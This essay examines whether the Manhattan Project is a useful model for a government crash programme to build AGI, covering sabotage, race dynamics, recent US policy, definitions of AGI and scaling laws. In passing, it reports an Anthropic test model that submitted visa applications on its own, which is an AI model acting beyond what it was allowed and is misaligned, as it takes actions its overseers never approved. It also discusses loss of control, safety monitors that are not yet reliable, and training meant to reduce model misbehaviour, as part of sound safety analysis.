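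Advocates of a Manhattan Project for AGI accept that it could be sabotaged but still support it. Aschenbrenner lists protection against sabotage and outright attack among the reasons the government must be involved. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work, warns that parts from existing supply chains could carry Chinese sabotage tools into the project's data centres. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, and moving production to the United States would take years, which may be too long. The report argues that this is no reason to stop, because the risk can be reduced, though with hard trade-offs.

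Advocates could also reply that, if AGI really is decisive, China has as much reason to sabotage a private company that is close to building it as it has to sabotage a government laboratory. Avoiding a state project would then remove only the public announcement. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the danger of sabotage grows with every step towards AGI, and a programme to get there faster would bring that danger forward.

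In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) go further, arguing that the belief that superintelligence gives its owner decisive power makes a race both attractive and extremely dangerous. A rival that shares the belief may go to war to avoid losing. Developers in a hurry are more likely to build a system they cannot control. If they do keep control, whoever commands the system may become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

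They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race. The invented numbers below illustrate this. Higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 for each | US 0, China 3 |
| United States races | US 3, China 0 | 1 for each |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one half. Inspections and other ways of checking what the other side is doing help by raising p. A public American call to race makes things worse, because it lowers China's estimate of the probability that the United States will hold back.

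An advocate of racing can reject these payoffs. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the United States and China would each do better to race, whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trust is not enough and only an enforceable agreement helps. The disagreement is therefore about whether the winner can safely use what it has built. Katzke and Futerman think the winner could easily lose control of it. Aschenbrenner fears that too, but he thinks a government with a clear lead could use part of that lead for safety work, which rival companies under commercial pressure might not do.

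That plan works only if the lead is large and the government is willing to use it up. Both are doubtful in a close race, which is when advocates think a project is most necessary. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a president who has to choose between delaying a training run by three months for safety and staying ahead of a China that has stolen the latest model. He admits he is not confident that a government would handle this well, but he is confident that start-ups would do worse.

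He also proposes giving other countries a reason not to race. Democracies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did in the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other countries that gave up their own projects would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. He takes this idea from the treaties under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons. But those treaties came after several powers already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union did not accept American offers of international control of atomic weapons while it had no bomb of its own. China would have to rely on an American promise during the years when a broken promise would be most dangerous to it.

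### What the US government has done

Since 2024, officials have sounded much like the advocates. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the American AI effort "Manhattan Project 2". His department descends from the wartime project and owns the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

The closest thing to a large central programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order's text, in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), begins with "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission has a different purpose, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as using AI to change how scientists do research and to speed up discovery. The Energy Department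 is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a "closed-loop" platform, in which AI systems help plan experiments and learn from the results.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, the department's first tasks under the order were to identify federal computers that could support the mission and to catalogue suitable datasets within 120 days. The administration hoped for better materials, semiconductors and energy technologies. By July 2026 the mission had 278 selected projects, whereas the Manhattan Project had one goal. Better semiconductors might help AGI arrive sooner, but the White House has not made AGI the mission's target.

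The names became more confusing in September 2026, when Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the order covers operations across the executive branch. An official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now says the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. Aschenbrenner's readers would take that to mean a race to build AI much smarter than people, but in the government's new vocabulary it means a race in AI, which the Genesis order had already declared. The website also calls the Genesis Mission an "SI-for-Science initiative" and lists it with faster permits for data centres, exports of American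 AI products and a competition for schools.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. He said its job is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It is a task force of officials, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and has no laboratory. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, as well as AI companies.

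The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. At the first meeting, its members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models themselves. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

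The administration's relationship with AI companies is also far from wartime control. In September 2026, AI chief executives signed an accord with Trump that he has called "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for removing burdensome regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

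None of these measures is a programme to build AGI. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science, the September order changes a word, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy and studies risks. In June 2026, a proposed amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) would have had a federal department write its own definitions of different tiers of AGI. If the government had a programme to build AGI, it would presumably have decided by then what it was trying to build.

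A government could run an AGI programme in secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, so official pages can't rule one out. But a programme on the scale that Aschenbrenner or the commission had in mind would need a large share of the world's AI chips and several hundred of its best-known researchers, and rival companies would notice if those chips or researchers disappeared.

The deadline for Aschenbrenner's forecast is the end of 2028, but parts of it already look right. He expected the national security agencies to become heavily involved around 2026 or 2027, and the director of national intelligence now chairs the main federal body on AI. He also expected companies to make more or less voluntary commitments to the government, but he thought these would lead to a merger. So far the companies have stayed separate, and the government has been their customer and, to a limited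 extent, their supervisor.

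## Whether AGI is as well specified a goal as the bomb was

The managers of a crash programme, and anyone forecasting how long it will take, need to be able to tell when it has succeeded. The Americans could easily tell in July 1945, when they tested the bomb. A government that set out to build AGI might find it very difficult, because people disagree about what AGI is and what would happen once it was built.

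### What made the bomb a clear goal

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI in a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They gave two reasons why the bomb made sense as a milestone. Nobody could doubt that a nuclear explosion had taken place, and the bomb had an immediate impact, because it helped to end the war quickly and then changed world politics for decades.

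They expect AGI to have neither property. In their view, no single level of ability has special importance, and a new system changes little until people have built products around it, trained staff and reorganised their work. They conclude that the managers of a Manhattan Project for AGI could not know when they had finished, or how much more they needed to spend. Nobody can work out how many data centres AGI would need the way Groves's engineers could work out the size of their factories from even a rough estimate of the critical mass.

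The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina made a related point in their 2019 paper *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which describes the bomb as a "highly constrained technical problem". Physicists knew that enough of the right kind of atom, packed into a small enough space, would explode. That left a list of hard but definite questions, such as how to separate uranium-235 and how to set off plutonium. Martin and Halina see no such list for AGI. They point out that scientists who study animals still disagree about what counts as general intelligence and how to test for it.

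This criticism largely doesn't apply to narrow AI, where the aim is often just to beat the best human at one task. But narrow AI is many separate projects, each with its own aim, and Martin and Halina argue that none resembles the Manhattan Project. An advocate of a crash programme has trouble naming a goal that is both clear and general.

### Effects, internal workings and test scores

Narayanan and Kapoor group definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's effects on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. They find a serious fault in each group.

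OpenAI's 2018 definition describes AGI by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI that did this would certainly be important, but whether it does so depends on society as well as on the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should not and will not let AI run large experiments on human subjects, so AI could not do a medical researcher's whole job however capable it became. A laboratory could not settle in advance whether a system met the definition, because no simulation is realistic enough to replace trials in thousands of workplaces. A company might learn that it had built AGI only years afterwards, once employers had tried its system almost everywhere. By then people would have moved to other tasks, so the work that counts as economically valuable would have changed too.

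Other researchers define AGI by a system's internal workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect, makes plans and learns new skills as people do. These things are hard to observe, so researchers have used behaviour as a substitute. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Engineers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without the humanlike abilities the tests were meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with chess. Language models play it badly, but one that can use the internet will download a chess program and beat anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor set this kind of definition aside, partly because they expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect.

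Definitions based on test scores are the most common and the easiest to apply. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, has a question about machines matching people that depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. However, developers work towards whatever the test measures, and may end up with a system that scores well but isn't much use.

A system can pass a test without being useful, though this is harder when the test consists of real paid work than when it is a written exam. Definitions based on effects have a problem that is harder to fix, because better tests would not make the effects arrive sooner.

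### Three verdicts on Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, shows how much the choice matters. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, gives the model 65 points on a combined index of tests, which ranks it first of 74 models. The median for comparable models is 40. But no score on the index marks the start of AGI, so anyone using it to decide whether a model is AGI has to choose a threshold.

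If AGI means doing most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, Fable 5.2 falls a little short, with a score of 41.3 per cent. The best score has risen by an average of about three percentage points a month since October 2025, and at that pace a model would pass 50 per cent in February 2027. If AGI requires 90 per cent instead, the date moves to about March 2028, or later if the last projects are the hardest.

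Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He based this judgment on trying the model on a range of difficult tasks. It turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console at the first attempt, although he could find no public instructions. It also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a piece on each of 35 major works. He found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version was dull, the next was childish, and the model noticed neither problem until he complained.

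By OpenAI's definition the answer is clearly no. Mollick says that his own, easier definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. When he asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make him $20,000 in a year, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments. The resulting plan would have impressed him if his MBA students had written it. The model estimated a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success. Mollick stopped the experiment before it took any customers' money, and judged that AI probably can't yet run a business reliably by itself.

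Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through society. If AI takes 30 years from the release of ChatGPT, the answer might become yes in 2052.

Whether Fable 5.2 is AGI is less certain under a definition based on internal workings. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor singled out learning from experience as something that models of the time could not do, and called it an open research problem. A model given help might work out how to use a new piece of software for one customer, but it would need the same help for the next, because the experience did not change the model. Fable 5.2 probably still fails this test, since Anthropic still improves its models by releasing new versions. Someone who cares more about reasoning might count it as AGI. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, solved two open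 problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

| What AGI has to do | Kind of definition | Verdict on Fable 5.2 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete half of the Remote Labor Index projects | Test score | Not quite | February 2027 |
| Complete 90 per cent of them | Test score | No | March 2028 |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Effects | No | 2052, if AI takes 30 years to spread |
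| Learn lasting new skills from experience | Internal workings | Probably not | None, since there is no trend to extend |

These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they differ by 25 years for the same technology. Some people would say AGI has already arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen thought OpenAI's o3 was AGI when it came out in April 2025. Mollick called o3 a "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities were very uneven. Nineteen months later, he used the same phrase for a far stronger model.

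A forecaster who applies the bomb's timeline to AI therefore has no clear point at which to start counting, because AI has several possible counterparts to the discovery of fission, and no clear event at which to stop. With the bomb, people have disputed only the starting point.

### The bomb's uncertain design

Defenders of the analogy can reply that the bomb looks well specified only in hindsight. The Americans knew they wanted a bomb but not how to make one. Ord diagrams the project, showing which steps were all necessary and which were alternatives. Uranium-235 and plutonium were alternatives, and so were the various ways of separating uranium. The Americans pursued both materials at once and finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other. The uranium route cost about three times as much and produced fewer bombs, but nobody could have been sure of that at the start.

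The design of the plutonium bomb also had to change completely during the project. Its designers first meant to use a gun, as in the uranium bomb, but the gun was too slow for plutonium that contained the impurity plutonium-240. This isotope forms when plutonium-239 in a reactor absorbs an extra neutron, and it is practically impossible to remove. In the summer of 1944, a year before Trinity, Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun and turned to implosion.

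Implosion was much harder. The explosives had to focus their force like lenses on the ball of plutonium at the centre, and the device that started the reaction inside the ball was also difficult to design. Ord doubts that the Americans could have finished in time without the experts John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. They were also lucky that someone had already thought of implosion. Ord suspects that if they had foreseen the problem from the beginning, they might have abandoned plutonium.

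So "constrained" is too strong for the engineering. A government can start a crash programme without knowing which design will work. But the history also supports Martin and Halina, because the scientists could tell from measurements that the gun would be too slow, and they rejected it without building and testing a bomb. Paying for several routes makes sense when the sponsor can tell which of them is working. If two independent routes each have an even chance of success, trying both raises the chance that at least one works to 75 per cent. A sponsor of AGI could also pay for several routes, but without an agreed test it might not know which to drop.

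### Narrower milestones

Forecasters can avoid some of the difficulty by predicting something more specific than AGI. The AI Futures Project does this with its "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, which is reached when a company forced to choose would pick AI over the best human researchers. Because this milestone concerns one kind of work in a handful of companies, people can judge whether it has been reached before hospitals or law firms adopt the technology.

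Whether a company meets the definition is still hard to observe, because it can keep both its people and its AI and never has to make the choice the definition describes. Outsiders have to infer the answer from how fast the company is progressing. The best evidence so far is METR's investigation of Anthropic, in which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed rests on a single score that combines many tests. Depending on how difficult those tests are assumed to be, the score had been rising at 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier rate.

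METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the detailed evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR on an important step, whereas physicists at Trinity could measure the explosion in several independent ways.

The automated coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for programming, has a similar weakness. The forecasters first tied it to METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of coding tasks AI can handle by how long they would take a person. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

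These milestones are still much better specified than AGI. People who argue about whether Fable 5.2 is AGI may agree on everything it can do and disagree only about the definition. If they agree on what counts as a superhuman AI researcher, they can still disagree about whether Anthropic has one, but they can know what evidence would change their minds.

### How quickly the effects would come

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about impact is part of a wider view, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, as people find uses for it, and to remain under human control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

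The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that this view is based only on the most cautious users. Narayanan and Kapoor had shown that institutions were slow to use AI for decisions such as criminal sentencing or diagnosing sepsis. The reply cites one survey in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Individuals had started using it without waiting for hospitals or law firms to approve.

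Surveys like these show how many people use AI but not how much they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Both sets of figures are now old, and neither shows how fast AI will spread.

The AI Futures Project's better argument is that most users don't matter much to its forecast. It expects the decisive early users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of how they use AI internally, are very good at using it and can adopt a new model at once. If the model speeds up their research, the next one arrives sooner, even if hospitals are slow to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left military uses out of their analysis, which is a large omission when AGI is being compared with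 a weapon.

The reply compares progress without sudden jumps to Mount Everest, which has no breaks in its surface but would still be a terrible place to ski. It also argues that a vague concept can be useful, citing a half-serious paper that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Height, weight and volume can give different answers about how large a long, thin snake is, but everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Likewise, people may disagree about whether the first candidate systems count as AGI and still agree about much stronger ones.

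That is a good answer to anyone who says AGI is meaningless, but it is less help to a programme manager, who wants to know that the work is done before the result is as obvious as a jumbo jet. The vagueness matters less if progress is fast. At the recent average pace, the best score on the Remote Labor Index would take about 13 months to go from 50 to 90 per cent. At twice that pace, it would take less than seven. Someone who expects very fast progress can therefore be relaxed about the exact definition of AGI, because they expect AI to meet every version of it soon.

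By November 2025 the two sides had found more agreement than their readers expected. Their joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone developed and deployed such a system within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. But they think that whether a system is AGI depends on its surroundings as well as the system itself, and that developers could reach AGI only through long experience in the real world. Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029.

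They also largely agree that self-improvement is what to watch for. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI might start to improve itself rapidly without meeting any definition of AGI, or might meet a definition without doing so, and they called for early warning of such self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still did not think that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

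### What a programme needs from its goal

The Manhattan Project also had an uncertain design and overcame that with money, parallel work and some luck, so uncertainty about the design of AGI is no objection to the analogy.

The lack of an agreed test is a better objection, but a sponsor can partly answer it by writing a test down. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission failed to do this because its definition of AGI contained two different targets. A more careful contract could specify a superhuman AI researcher, or a list of jobs that a system must do for a year without help. Developers would then work to meet those terms, and might do so without producing what the government wanted. Los Alamos did not have this problem, because the only way to produce a nuclear explosion was to build a working nuclear device.

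Uncertainty about a technology's effects matters more to whether a programme should hurry than to whether it could succeed. Historians still argue about whether the two bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to bring about Japan's surrender, but nobody needed to settle that to know that the bomb worked. The case for racing to AGI, by contrast, depends on its effects coming quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a lead of a few months is worth little if countries take decades to put AI to use. But if AI companies can use each new model to speed up their research, those few months could matter a great deal, even if people don't agree that the model is AGI.

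## Whether the science AGI needs is already known

A crash programme needs workable science as well as a clear goal. A second common objection to the analogy is that money sped up the bomb because physicists had already done most of the physics, whereas nobody yet knows the principles of intelligence. On this view, a Manhattan Project for AGI would pay engineers to build something that scientists can't explain.

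### Einsteins and Manhattan Projects

Martin and Halina call it a myth that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of nuclear physics. When the project began in 1942, its scientists could draw on about half a century of research. Physicists had discovered the neutron in 1932 (Martin and Halina give 1930), and during the 1930s they worked out how the particles in a nucleus interact and how it can split, so very little nuclear physics was left to do. Martin and Halina think secrecy helped to create the myth. The government classified the engineering, while physicists published their basic research before and after the war, so outsiders could read only about the physics.

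They argue that AI researchers have no such foundation. Scientists know a good deal about the brain mechanisms behind sophisticated behaviour but still lack even a basic understanding of how animals learn flexibly and reason about the world. The spending on the bomb paid off because the project started from well-understood principles. When the principles are unknown or still changing, a crash programme "would be a much riskier investment".

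John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, had expressed a similar idea. In *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite*, the journalist John Markoff quotes him as writing in 1978 that human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". In McCarthy's obituary, Markoff (2011) gives the requirements as "1.8 Einsteins and one-tenth the resources of the Manhattan Project".

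Neither version puts the Einsteins before the money, but McCarthy clearly thought ideas were what AI lacked. In his 1973 memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that any government policy on funding AI would disappoint if it ignored the state of the science. Johnson (1984) reports in *Machinery of the Mind* that McCarthy thought it possible that "all we lack is one Einstein", but more likely that AI would be a slow science like genetics. In genetics, about a century passed between Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas and the discovery of the structure of DNA.

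AI companies long ago spent as much as McCarthy thought AGI would need. Ord puts the cost of the bomb at about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, so McCarthy was asking for between $3 billion and $9 billion, and the companies have now spent far more than that. If he was right, AGI can still lack only scientific breakthroughs on the scale of Einstein's.

John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford is an early example of funding that came before the necessary science was known. In 1963 he told the Pentagon's research agency that building a thinking machine would take about a decade. The Pentagon paid for the work, and by the mid-1980s many scientists considered it a failure, according to Markoff. But the laboratory also lacked computing power. Davidson estimates that nobody could afford as much as a human brain has until 2000, so the failure doesn't show whether the lack of science or the lack of computing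 power mattered more.

### What the bomb's budget paid for

The Manhattan Project's spending records support Martin and Halina. About two thirds of the money was spent on building plants and one third on running them. The Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium by gaseous diffusion cost 27 per cent of the total, and 89 per cent of that was for construction. Only 8 per cent of the project's money was spent on science, half of it at Los Alamos. Ord quotes an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists, at most 2 per cent of the half a million people who worked on the project.

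However, a small budget for science doesn't prove that little science was missing. Ord divides the steps towards the bomb into those that needed "insight" and those that needed "grind". Insight is sudden progress by very talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that a sponsor can get with large amounts of money or less skilled labour. Most real work is a mixture of the two. Scientists were cheap to employ but almost impossible to find in greater numbers, so the spending figures make the steps that needed insight look easier than they were.

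Several of those steps came after the discovery of fission. One was the realization that a bomb needs fast neutrons. Slow neutrons seemed the natural choice because uranium-235 absorbs them more readily, but a reaction that relies on them is so slow that its heat drives the uranium apart before much of it has split. With fast neutrons, each step of the chain reaction takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, and the 80 doublings that a bomb needs take less than a millionth. British and Soviet physicists worked this out for themselves, but the Americans had to be told, and the Germans seem never to have considered a fast-neutron bomb.

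The mistake about graphite was less excusable. Britain and Germany made the same faulty measurement, perhaps because both had impure samples, and both ruled graphite out. The Americans eventually corrected the British. Soviet physicists had published the right answer in an American journal in 1940, but the Germans apparently missed it. Ord observes that the measurement shouldn't have been very hard, but that a team with a wrong result had little reason to repeat it.

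Even the Americans ran into unknown physics late in the project. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford started up, ran for some hours and then died down by itself. The chain reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbed enough neutrons to stop it, which is called reactor poisoning. As a precaution, DuPont's engineers had built about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. Adding uranium to those channels gave the reactor enough neutrons to keep going.

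The US government later tried to keep the problem secret. According to Ord, one sentence about poisoning slipped into the first edition of its public report on the bomb. Officials removed the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line realised it must be important.

Martin and Halina are right that little physics remained to be done, but some of it was decisive. One bad measurement kept Germany from building a graphite reactor. Still, physicists knew how to close most of these gaps. They knew from theory which properties of graphite or uranium mattered, and they could measure those properties by experiment. AI researchers have plenty of experiments, but they have no comparable theory for working out which measurements would show whether a design can reach AGI.

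### How money bought time

The Americans dealt with much of their uncertainty by paying for several methods at once. Suppose a programme has four methods, exactly one of which works, and each takes two years to test. Testing them one at a time takes two, four, six or eight years with equal probability, an average of five. Testing all four together takes two years. The sponsor pays for four tests instead of an average of two and a half, so it spends 60 per cent more to save an average of three years.

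The real project did slightly better than this. Late in the war its engineers realised that each separation method was most efficient at a different stage of enrichment, so they ran the uranium through the methods in sequence, which greatly increased output. Thermal diffusion could not have produced bomb material by itself, but it made a good first stage and took only 1 per cent of the budget. Managers could also move money to whichever bomb was falling behind, which Ord thinks is partly why both were ready at almost the same time.

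None of this helps if the right method is missing from the list. The wartime centrifuge teams had money and a sound principle, but Ord thinks they committed too early to one basic design and tried only small changes to it. The improvements that later made centrifuges the best method used engineering techniques that already existed. In this case the hurry may have done harm by discouraging people from rethinking the design.

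The other nuclear powers give a rough idea of how much later the bomb would have come without the Manhattan Project. Without its spies, the Soviet Union would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 instead of 1949, and later still if Hiroshima had not shown that one was possible. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, even though its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. But American physicists with an ordinary peacetime budget might have been quicker than any of these countries.

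A reasonable guess is that without the Manhattan Project, somebody would have tested an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1955. If so, the project saved five to ten years and roughly halved the time from the discovery of fission to a bomb.

The Manhattan Project could not have saved much more time by starting earlier. If Groves had taken over in October 1939 with unlimited money, he would have had no plutonium, and his scientists would have been planning a slow-neutron bomb that couldn't work. He could have bought uranium and graphite and paid for more experiments, so some of the three years before 1942 were wasted. But the science would still have taken some of that time, however much anyone spent.

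### Scaling laws and critical masses

AI companies do have one regularity that tells them what money will buy. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its error measures how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. OpenAI's scaling-law paper of 2020 found that, when a model's size and data grow in proportion, the error falls as a power of the computing used in training:

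error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. The pattern held as computation varied by a factor of more than ten million, so a company can fit the curve to small training runs and estimate the error of a large one before paying for it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using runs that took at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

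The curve doesn't show what a model with a given error will be able to do. It applies to models that share the same basic design and have enough text to learn from, and it doesn't cover the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. No theory explains how far the curve will continue. Some details of the curve have also been wrong. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that companies had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. They trained a model a quarter of the size of DeepMind's previous one on more than four times as much text, and it did better with the same amount of computation.

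A physicist calculates a critical mass from properties of the material, such as how readily neutrons split its nuclei and how many new neutrons each fission releases. Frisch and Peierls had to guess how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and they guessed too high, so their critical radius was about a quarter of the true value. Their critical mass was much further off, because mass grows with the cube of the radius. Once laboratories had measured these properties, the same kind of calculation became reliable.

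The MAUD Committee's report of July 1941 shows how much a government could learn from such calculations four years before the first atomic bomb. The table compares the report's estimates for a uranium bomb with what happened, according to Ord.

| Quantity | MAUD estimate | Outcome | Outcome as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in each bomb | 10 kg | About 50 to 60 kg | 5 to 6 |
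| Force of the explosion, in tons of TNT | 3,600 | About 13,000 | 4 |
| Cost of the plants | $20 million | At least $870 million | More than 40 |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million | 70 |

The committee's physics estimates were even better than the table suggests, because the Hiroshima bomb contained more than twice as much uranium as it needed. Its cost estimates were far worse, because they depended on factories that nobody had built. British ministers in 1941 therefore knew what they would get but badly underestimated what it would cost. AI companies are in nearly the opposite position. They can estimate quite well what a given reduction in error will cost, but they don't know how large a reduction they need.

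### Progress without a theory of intelligence

AI developers have made a lot of progress without the principles that Martin and Halina thought were missing. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, along with a new algorithm for another problem that had been open for decades, finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three people who published the algorithm wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had checked, simplified and explained them.

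In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) gave the time to human-level AI as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" and said that bigger neural networks or computers a thousand times faster would not be enough. He expected that researchers would need fundamental new ideas, but he also wrote that a learning system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding". Engineers built steam engines without such understanding, and used them to pump water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of a theory of how they work.

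The objection is therefore much weaker than it was in 2019. Martin and Halina were right that funding AI without a theory was risky, but the investment has produced good results so far. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can check a finished proof. Developers can let a model try thousands of approaches and keep whatever passes. No such check exists for a business plan or a medical decision, so success in proving theorems is weaker evidence of progress on those.

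The proofs also blur Ord's distinction between insight and grind. Groves could not hire a second John von Neumann, but a company whose model can find the main idea of a proof can run more copies of it, so in that field more computing power produces more insight. According to the Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a long-standing conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run. If models become equally good at finding new ways to build AI, a shortage of exceptional scientists will no longer limit how much money can achieve.

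Ideas in AI research take longer to check, because testing one may require an expensive training run. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already helps a good deal, but they don't show whether it helps by producing new ideas or by speeding up programming.

### The understanding that control requires

A developer may be able to build AGI without understanding it, but would probably have trouble controlling it. Before Trinity, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They used what they knew about nuclear reactions to calculate that it almost certainly would not. AI developers have no equivalent calculation to show that a new model will behave safely.

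Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside the company's models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The team has turned from explaining networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has made more progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

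Lindsey also wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But in May an earlier study from the company, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov and colleagues, had found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut their own misbehaviour to about zero on a rather different test. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits. So researchers have to find out which methods generalise by trying them.

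Lindsey's team can't fully explain some of the most capable models in the world. This is stronger evidence that an AGI programme would be unsafe than that it would be slow, because those models became so capable without anyone fully understanding them.

### What more money would bring forward

The premise that concentrated money would bring AGI sooner is most convincing for computing power. Building chips and data centres is grind, like building the plants at Oak Ridge. If a government merged five equal AI companies, the new project could train a model with five times the computation that any of them could afford alone. If spending on training runs grows as it did between 2012 and 2018, at least tenfold every two years, the merger would make that much computation available at most about 17 months sooner. That gain is useful but much smaller than the five to ten years that the Manhattan Project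 may have saved.

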